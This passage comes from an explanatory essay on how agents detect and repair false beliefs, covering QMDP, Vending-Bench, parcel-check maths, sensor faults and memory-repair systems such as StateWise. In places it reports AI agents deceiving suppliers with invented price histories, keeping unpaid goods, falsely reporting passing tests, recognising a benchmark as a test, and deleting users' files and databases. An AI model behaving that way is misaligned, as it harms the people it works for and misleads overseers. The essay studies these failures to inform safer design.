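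Smith objects that the same reasoning would defeat the Prospective View. In her example, a doctor, Harry, can leave a patient's tremor untreated or try one of two treatments, each of which could leave the patient without the use of a hand. He has no probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that leaving the tremor untreated does not have the greatest expected value. Smith thinks a conscientious doctor would still leave it untreated rather than risk the hand, even though he would know that this is wrong on the Prospective View. The example depends on this judgement, which some readers may not share, since the colleague's remark is evidence that at least one treatment is less dangerous than it sounds. But the example does show that expected value can be as hard to discover as the best outcome. Feldman similarly doubts that turning to expected utility lets utilitarians answer the complaint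 that their theory is impractical.

Another answer is that Jill objectively ought to give A and subjectively ought to give B. Zimmerman rejects this because it gives her two verdicts instead of one. Whether she is to blame seems to depend on the subjective verdict. Suppose a falsified trial report had made Jill 99% sure that A was the cure. On her evidence, giving A would then have an expected value of 48.5, against 40 for B. If A killed John, whoever falsified the report would be at fault. If she gave A at even odds and John recovered, she would still deserve criticism for the gamble. Someone who holds the Objective View can accept both judgements by saying that a person can do the wrong thing without being to blame.

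This defence has limits. An agent may be at fault earlier for not looking when it could easily have done so, or it may be at fault for treating a likely belief as certain. Claude Mythos 5 was hardly at fault for believing the instructions that described its environment as a simulation, but it should have asked before publishing the harmful package.

### The QMDP shortcut

Planning with the whole belief gives the right answer for Jill and for the robot in the corridor, but exact planning over many steps takes a lot of computation. *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) studied a shortcut called QMDP. The name comes from Q, the usual symbol for the value of an action, and MDP, a POMDP in which the agent can see the state.

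QMDP begins by solving the easier problem, in which the agent always sees the state. This gives Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. It then averages over the agent's belief,

Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q(s, a)

and picks the action with the highest result. The averaging takes account of uncertainty about the present, so QMDP would choose drug B for Jill. But the values inside the sum assume that the agent will see the state from the next step onwards. In effect, QMDP assumes that all uncertainty disappears after one action, whatever the action is.

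Its flaw is easiest to see in a variant of the tiger problem. Suppose the game ends when the agent opens a door, and each step of delay multiplies the payoff by 0.9. The agent can look through a keyhole, which has a 1-point penalty and shows exactly where the tiger is, or wait, which has no penalty but gives no information. When the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, the values are as follows.

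| Action | Value according to QMDP | True value, if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door | −45 | −45 |
| Wait | 9 | 7.2 |
| Look | 8 | 8 |

QMDP assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is at the next step whether or not it looks, so it assigns no value to looking. It rates waiting exactly 1 point above looking, whatever the agent believes, and waiting would still rate higher if looking lost the agent only a hundredth of a point. After waiting, the agent still has even odds on where the tiger is, so it repeats the calculation and waits for ever, earning nothing. An agent that looked and then opened the safe door would score 8.

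QMDP does better in the original tiger problem, where the agent cannot wait without listening. It listens until it is 90% sure, because opening a door any sooner is too dangerous, so it gathers information as a side effect of delaying that risk. With hearing that is 85% accurate, this gives the best possible policy. With hearing that is 65% accurate, it opens a door once the reports for one side outnumber those for the other by four, while the optimal policy that Kaelbling and colleagues found requires a lead of five.

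### Errors that actions preserve

An agent's action also affects what it observes next, and so whether it ever finds out it was wrong. Suppose crossing a ramp saves a robot 5 minutes if the ramp is safe, but loses it 20 if the ramp is slippery. There are 100 such ramps, 90 of them safe, and the robot's first impression of each is right 80% of the time. To the robot, 26 ramps will look slippery, and 18 of those are safe.

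The correct probability that a slippery-looking ramp is actually slippery is 8/26, or 0.31. Crossing one therefore loses 2.7 minutes on average, and a robot that considers only the present trip goes round. Going round doesn't show the robot whether the ramp is slippery, so it makes the same choice every day. Two slippery ramps look safe, but the robot crosses them, slips and learns that they are slippery. In the end, it still wrongly avoids 18 safe ramps but no longer mistakes any slippery ramp for a safe one.

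When one crossing is enough to show whether a doubtful ramp is safe, the robot should try it if it expects to use the ramp at least twice, because the likely saving on the second trip outweighs the 2.7-minute loss on the first. But if a fall would destroy the robot, a loss equivalent to 10,000 minutes, it would need about 890 trips to justify the test. Some false beliefs about danger are therefore not worth testing, because the test is too risky.

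Shopkeepers face the same problem, since a product that is not on the shelf cannot sell. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) is a simulation in which a language-model agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days. The agent sees its sales but not the demand it failed to meet. If it wrongly decides that nobody wants a certain drink and stops stocking it, its later sales figures will not reveal the mistake.

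In the simulation, a false belief can also produce evidence that seems to confirm it. When fewer than five units of a product are on the shelf, its appeal falls in proportion, so a popular drink with two units on the shelf has 40% of its normal appeal. If an agent stocks only two units because it expects weak sales, the low stock itself reduces sales. Four of the five agents in the study earned less than a simple rule-based program. Shi and colleagues report that the agents had trouble using feedback to improve their policies, but they also found other causes, including poor stock management and attempts at impossible actions.

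### Vending-Bench

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), an earlier vending-machine test, shows how a small error about the state can grow. It gave an agent $500 and a simulated machine, and charged it $2 a day. The agent ordered goods by email and told a second program, which stood in for a human worker, to put them in the machine. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

The agents' failures usually began on the morning of an expected delivery. The agent assumed that the goods had arrived because a supplier's email had given that date, but deliveries could come later in the day. The agent ordered the machine restocked, received an error because the goods were not there, and looked for a drastic explanation.

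Some numbers show how mild the evidence was. Suppose 98% of suppliers send the goods, and half of the parcels that are sent arrive by the morning of the due date. If there is nothing there in the morning, the probability that the supplier never sent the goods is

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.5) ≈ 0.04

If 99% of parcels arrive by the next morning and this one still hasn't, the figure rises to 0.67. Checking again a day later would nearly always have settled the matter. But an agent that gives late delivery zero probability can explain the error only as fraud or a broken system.

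In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet misremembered the rules. It thought the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It declared the business closed, then treated the continuing $2 fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock only once, before the goods arrived. It accused the supplier of keeping its money and sent a series of legal threats, while the goods lay in storage and the fees used up its funds.

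Each of these agents stopped doing the things that would have shown it was wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from the same mistake, though only after more than 800 messages. It reread an email, noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to restock, and concluded that the goods had since arrived. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless had the best average, about $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. Its worst run ended with $476 and no sales.

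Backlund and Petersson doubt that a full memory caused the collapses. The agents saw only the latest 30,000 tokens of their history, and the day this memory filled up was barely correlated with the day sales stopped (0.167 across nine models). Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its memory was full and Sonnet 51 days after. A full memory therefore cannot be the only cause, but forgetting may still have contributed to the collapses that came after the agents had lost the early part of their history.

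### What later versions found

In *Vending-Bench 2*, a run lasts a simulated year and the score is the money the agent has at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs, which made the benchmark, added difficulties including dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, so an agent can misjudge people as well as deliveries. In Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, Andon Labs says GPT-5.1 did poorly mainly because it trusted its suppliers and surroundings too much. In one case it paid a supplier before agreeing the details of the order, and the supplier had gone out of business.

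Scores have risen since. GPT-6 Astra leads Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* table with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, but the gap could just as easily come from poor bargaining or pricing as from false beliefs. In its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), the main problem is that the models deceive others. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to show suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

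Claude Fable 5.2 made the opposite error to GPT-5.1's in a November 2026 result, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs. The model recognised the test and remembered details from the original paper. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions, and suspected that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts and finished twelfth.

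Fable 5.2 was largely right about its situation, since the test does include suppliers that cheat or go bankrupt. But its score was the money it had at the end of the year, and an agent whose supplier goes bankrupt needs a new supplier whether the bankruptcy was bad luck or part of the test's design. Its small orders also gave it little chance to learn which suppliers would honour large ones. The model also bargained weakly, so the report does not establish that suspicion caused its low ranking.

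## Detecting and repairing a wrong estimate

An agent can often correct a false belief by looking again before it acts. But looking takes time and money, and some beliefs matter far more than others, so the agent has to decide which ones to check and when.

### When a check pays

Suppose a shop's agent is about to post a parcel to an address it stored some time ago, and it estimates a 10% chance that the customer has moved. It can post the parcel, hold it at a cost of $10 in delay, or spend $1 to check the address first. If it posts the parcel to the wrong address, the shop loses the parcel.

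Let p be the probability that the address is wrong, L the value of the parcel, h the cost of holding it back and c the cost of the check. Posting without a check loses pL on average. With a perfect check, the agent pays c every time and holds the parcel back only when the address is wrong, so it loses c + ph on average. The check therefore pays when

p(L − h) > c

or in words, when the probability of an error times the loss avoided exceeds the cost of checking. Here that means any parcel worth more than $20. For an $80 parcel, posting unchecked loses $8 on average and checking first loses $2.

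This rule applies when the agent would post the parcel without a check. If the risk is so high that the agent would instead hold the parcel back, a check can prevent a needless delay and is worthwhile when (1 − p)h > c.

In decision theory, the value of information is the average gain from learning something before making a choice. In an example from *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011), an agent that acts immediately can expect a payoff of 1. If it learns the state first, it gets 3 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, for an average of 7/3. The value of the information is therefore 7/3 − 1 = 4/3.

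A check is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, warn against valuing a check by how much it should lower the risk of the planned action, because on average a check doesn't lower that risk. In the parcel example, a perfect check cuts the risk from 10% to zero nine times in ten and raises it to 100% one time in ten, so the average stays at 10%. The agent gains only because it holds the parcel back when the check raises the risk to 100%.

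### False alarms and missed errors

Most checks make mistakes. Let m be the probability that a check passes a wrong address, and f the probability that it flags a right one. The check now catches only a fraction 1 − m of the errors, and each false alarm causes a needless delay, so it pays when

p(1 − m)(L − h) > c + (1 − p)fh

If both error rates are 10%, a parcel has to be worth more than $31 instead of $20. A flag is also weaker evidence of a wrong address than these error rates suggest. Out of 100 addresses, the check flags nine of the ten wrong ones and nine of the 90 right ones, so half of the flagged addresses are right.

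| Value of the parcel | Average loss if posted unchecked | With a perfect check | With a check that errs 10% of the time | If held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $3.05 | $10 |
| $80 | $8.00 | $2.00 | $3.60 | $10 |
| $1,000 | $100.00 | $2.00 | $12.80 | $10 |

The unreliable check is not worth making for the $1,000 parcel. Even after it confirms the address, a 1.2% chance of error remains, which costs $12 on average, so the agent would hold the parcel back anyway. Wang and colleagues prove that with a single imperfect check, an agent should act at low stakes and decline without checking at very high ones. If the check is cheap enough, the agent should use it at stakes in between, which here run from $31 to $720.

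A second check can extend that range. If the agent posts the $1,000 parcel only after two independent checks confirm the address, its average loss falls to $5.52. But if the second check repeats the first one's mistakes, the average loss is $13.62, so holding the parcel back is better.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into AMV-Guard, a program that estimates how likely an agent's stored facts are to be wrong and decides which to check before each action. In one experiment, they held the action and the evidence fixed and changed only the size of the possible loss. AMV-Guard ran a check in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium-loss cases and 63% of the high-loss cases.

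They also tested it on ToolSandbox, a simulation of everyday software tools in which some facts had changed and some checks were unreliable or unavailable.

| Method | Harmful actions | Average cost of checks | Cases in which the agent acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 67% | 0 | 100% |
| Check everything | 24% | 1.98 | 63% |
| AMV-Guard | 0% | 1.22 | 44% |

AMV-Guard avoided harm partly by acting less often. Its harm rate of zero also leaves out cases where the agent had misunderstood the task from the start. With those included, 7% of runs did harm. In a second simulation, AppWorld, a simplified version of AMV-Guard let through harmful actions in 8% of cases, compared with 19% for an agent that never checked, but it completed only 28% of tasks, compared with 35.5%.

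### Choosing which facts to check

An agent that can make only a few checks may check the wrong facts. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave language models six short memories about a business and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. One memory recorded that a discount had driven customers away and that nobody should use it again. A newer record had withdrawn this ban, and any model that looked up the memory's source would see the correction.

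The models looked up the source of the memory containing the outdated ban only about one time in five, and they followed the ban in roughly three quarters of runs. When Nakayashiki redirected one of the two checks to that memory, correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. When the memory described the discount without mentioning a ban, the models looked up its source about 70% of the time, so they seem to have treated the ban as settled.

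Showing the models when each source had last changed hardly affected what they checked. Advising them to prefer checking memories that limit a possible action worked almost as well as choosing the right memory for them. That advice suited the test because the outdated memory limited the most tempting action. It would help less if the outdated memory wrongly described something as safe.

### Redundant sensors and shared faults

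Methods of checking differ in the errors they can find.

| Method | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sensors | A fault in one of them | A fault they share |
| Reading back the result | An action that silently failed | Damage that nobody can undo |
| Expiry dates | Facts that have probably changed | Facts that changed early or were never true |
| Revoking contradicted records | Old facts that newer evidence contradicts | Changes that nobody reported |
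| Asking a person | Misunderstood wishes | Mistakes that the person shares |

With three sensors, a program can follow the two that agree and ignore the third. This works if faults are independent, but a common-cause fault affects several sensors at once. The table gives the chance that most of the sensors are wrong, assuming each has a 1% chance of failing on a flight and failed sensors agree with each other.

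| Number of sensors | If all faults are independent | If 5% of faults affect every sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

Going from three sensors to five makes the system about 30 times safer if the faults are independent, but only about 1.5 times safer if one fault in twenty is shared.

On 27 November 2008 an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in France, killing all seven people on board. Two of its angle-of-attack sensors had stopped moving in level flight and stayed stuck until the end (BEA, *Information Sheet I*). They stuck at almost the same angle, 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and the crew did not notice, according to the full report, quoted by Code7700. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that someone had rinsed dust off the aircraft without properly shielding the sensors, so water entered at least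 two of the three and later froze.

A majority vote would have favoured the two frozen angle-of-attack sensors. Comparing their readings with the aircraft's speed could have exposed the fault, because an aircraft that slows down in level flight has to fly at a larger angle of attack, and these readings did not change. Instead, the crew slowed down to test the stall protection system, which relies on the angle of attack, and lost control. A test can be dangerous if a safe outcome depends on the thing being tested.

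In 2014, on an A321 near Pamplona, engineers on the ground suspected that two sensors had frozen and were reporting too large an angle of attack. The flight-control system had already rejected the third sensor's data unit, according to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*. The crew regained the autopilot by switching off a second unit, which disabled the protection based on the false angles. Airbus then warned airlines that sensors blocked at the same angle could wrongly trigger this protection.

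Sensors of different kinds are less likely to share a fault. For example, ice that jams a vane does not affect a gyroscope. Software agents need similar variety in their sources. An agent that searches the same memory twice will probably find the same outdated entry both times.

### Reading back the result

An agent can catch a failed action by checking the result before relying on it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* records a user's report that Google's coding agent Gemini CLI tried to create a folder, failed, misread the failure and then permanently deleted his files. Listing the folders before the next step would have shown that the new one did not exist.

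In the *Experience Rot* tests, reading back corrected most errors but at least doubled the number of model calls. An agent can avoid some of the extra calls by reading back only when later steps depend on the result or when the action may fail without an error message.

Reading back does not help if the agent reads from the wrong place. In *Antigravity bug* (2026), a user of Google's programming tool Antigravity complained that the agent had reported new files and passing tests when none of the files existed on disk. The user discovered this by inspecting the disk with other tools. The agent later explained that it had treated a separate copy of the file system as the real one. The report is unverified, but reading back from such a copy would confirm the original mistake every time.

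### Expiry dates

Some facts change without the agent doing anything, so it has no result to read back. An expiry date tells it when such a fact is due for another check. If customers move at a rate of λ per year, the probability that an address is out of date after t years is 1 − e^(−λt). Setting this equal to c/(L − h), the point at which a perfect check starts to pay, gives the expiry time

t = −ln(1 − c/(L − h)) / λ

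Suppose the average customer moves every five years, so λ is 0.2.

| Value of the parcel | Time until the address needs another check |
|---|---|
| $25 | 4 months |
| $80 | 26 days |
| $1,000 | 2 days |

The same address needs a different expiry date for each of three actions, so storing one date per fact will cause too many checks before minor actions or too few before major ones. A better design stores when the agent last confirmed the fact and roughly how often such facts change, then calculates the expiry date for each action.

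An expired fact is usually still true. After 26 days, an address in this example has a 98.6% chance of being right, so a program that deletes expired entries will mostly delete correct ones. Expiry dates also don't help detect an address that was wrong from the start, or one that became wrong when the customer moved the day after confirming it.

### Revoking contradicted records

If the agent learns that a fact has changed, it should stop using the old record at once. Knowing where a record came from doesn't show whether it is still current. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation, which is still genuine after someone cancels the booking. Many memory systems therefore mark an old record as invalid and keep it as history, but the mark protects the agent only if the search program leaves marked records out of searches for current facts.

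In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems and nine language models on scenarios in which an old rule allowed something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and a newer rule forbade it. Two of the memory systems, Graphiti with its normal settings and Mem0 with its built-in filter switched off, returned the revoked rule every time and ranked it above its replacement.

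| Protection, for those two systems | Trials with the unsafe action |
|---|---|
| None | 43% |
| Instruction to ignore outdated facts | 37% |
| Review of the chosen action | 18% |
| Filter that removes revoked records from the search | 0% |

The instruction helped little because the retrieved text did not show which rule was outdated. The filter worked only where the system had marked the old rule as outdated. When Shen and colleagues gave the systems ordinary text saying that a rule had changed, Graphiti marked the old rule in four of nine scenarios, Zep in six, and the other three systems in none. Zep also did not expose its marks to the programs that used it.

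Shen and colleagues wrote a program that looks for contradictory records and withholds the older one. An early version assumed that records higher in the search results were newer. On a system that gave no dates, it withheld the current rule and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%. The final version keeps both records if it cannot tell which is older.

Revoking a record can leave conclusions based on it in place. If an agent has planned a delivery route from an old address, correcting the address does not correct the route. *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026) proposes that an agent's memory should record what each conclusion depends on, so that when someone withdraws a piece of evidence, a program can find everything built on it without erasing the history.

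The agent also needs to repeat this check just before it acts. *Global Coherence* (2026) tested this with eight sources that each fed three other documents, replacing one source after the agent had made its plan. The new version contained the same value, so comparing values could not detect the change. Checks made at planning time missed the outdated documents in all eight cases, while programs that reread the version numbers before acting detected all of them. The test was built to show this failure, so it doesn't measure how common the failure is.

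### Asking a person

Some facts, such as which of two designs a developer prefers, are not in any file or sensor reading. A person may also know about a change that nobody has recorded.

A person asked to approve an action can share the agent's mistake. Alexey Grigorev approved the command that deleted his live systems because he thought the record listed only duplicates. A question about the command alone gave him no reason to reconsider. If the agent had shown him the record and asked whether he wanted to delete everything on it, he could have seen the live systems there. Frequent requests for approval can also teach people to agree without reading.

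### Repairing the record behind an action

Refusing a bad action does not remove the false belief that led to it, so the agent may propose the action again. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tries to find and correct the belief itself. From 100 real sessions between users and coding agents, a language model picked out 60 cases in which an agent seemed to rely on an earlier fact despite contrary evidence, with visible consequences such as a failed task. The researchers checked the passages the model cited and their order, and kept 40 cases. These are still only candidate cases, and most come from one family of agents. A session could contain more than one case, so the count does not show that 40% of sessions had the problem.

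The resulting system, StateWise, steps in when an agent proposes an action that would change something:

1. It removes or alters one stored record at a time, keeps everything else the same and has the agent plan again. If the proposed action changes, that record matters. For serious actions, it also keeps records whose influence is unclear.
2. It checks the age and source of these records, whether they apply to this task and whether newer evidence contradicts them. If doubt remains, it looks up facts that a program can observe and asks the developer about intentions.
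3. It classes each record as valid, defective or unresolved. An unresolved record stops the action.
4. It corrects defective records only where the evidence applies, and keeps the old versions as history.
5. The agent plans again from the corrected memory, and a separate check compares the new action with the safety rules and permissions.

For example, an agent's record lists a branch, or line of development, in a software project as unprotected. The agent proposes a command that would overwrite the branch's history. StateWise looks up the current setting, finds that the branch is now protected, and corrects the record. The agent then submits its change for review instead.

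Peng and colleagues tested the effect of a single record across 150 tasks, using GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent had to act in 125 of the tasks and stop in the other 25.

| Condition | Correct outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct record | 80.7% | 0% |
| Corrupted record | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Corrupted record, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the corrupted record prevented most of the harm, but the agent then lacked a fact it needed to finish the task. This is another reason to check an expired record instead of deleting it.

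StateWise did better with a corrupted record than the ordinary agent did with a correct one. Repairing the record cannot fully explain this, so the fresh evidence from StateWise's checks probably helped in other ways. Running StateWise on correct records would show how much of the gain came from repair. Seeing no unsafe actions in 150 tasks is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

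### Approval, refreshing and repair

Simpler remedies helped much less when the record was wrong.

| Remedy | Correct outcomes | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for approval | 36.0% | 0% |
| Asking for approval and giving reasons | 40.7% | 0% |
| Prompting the agent to refresh its information | 42.0% | 15.3% |
| StateWise | 88.7% | 0% |

StateWise's score here comes from a second set of 150 tasks, 105 of which required an action. The approval figures may come from the first set, because the share of actions completed with simple approval, 23.2%, equals 29 out of 125 but no whole number out of 105. Either way, a difference between the sets would not easily explain such a large gap.

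The approval step prevented harm because the simulated developers rejected bad proposals, but it did not give the agent the correct fact. The prompt to refresh left the agent to decide when and what to check. The agent checked in 105 of the 150 tasks but often failed to find or correct the record that mattered. Nakayashiki's models had a similar problem choosing what to check.

Peng and colleagues also ran 32 sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except the stored memory between tasks. With StateWise, the agent completed 93% of the later tasks correctly, about the same as an agent that started with correct memory. With each of the other remedies tested, including a system that intervened in risky actions, the agent completed at most 6% correctly, because the false record was still in memory.

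When the researchers switched off either the checking or the repair, the agent no longer completed any of the tasks that required an action. StateWise therefore needs both, but part of the drop comes from its design, which prevents it from acting on a record it cannot resolve.

These results call for caution mainly because Peng and colleagues designed both the tests and the system. Each task had one faulty record, and simulated developers answered the questions. StateWise also received a description of each tool, including which command could check which kind of fact. It did equally well on 106 tasks with new combinations of facts and tools, but it had tool descriptions for those too. In ordinary use, someone would have to write these descriptions, and some facts would have no reliable source to check.

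If a checking command reads an old copy of a setting, it will confirm the old record, and StateWise will class that record as valid. The search for influential records could also fail if two of them contain the same mistake, because the agent may propose the same action when only one of them is removed.

A belief that the agent never stored is even harder to find. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Removing stored records one by one cannot expose that guess, because it was never stored. AMV-Guard instead lists what must be true for a proposed action to be safe, based partly on the rules of the tool the agent is using. This might have prompted a check of the guess, but only if the rules covered shared volumes or the model listed the possibility itself. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AMV-Guard cannot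 check an assumption missing from its list.
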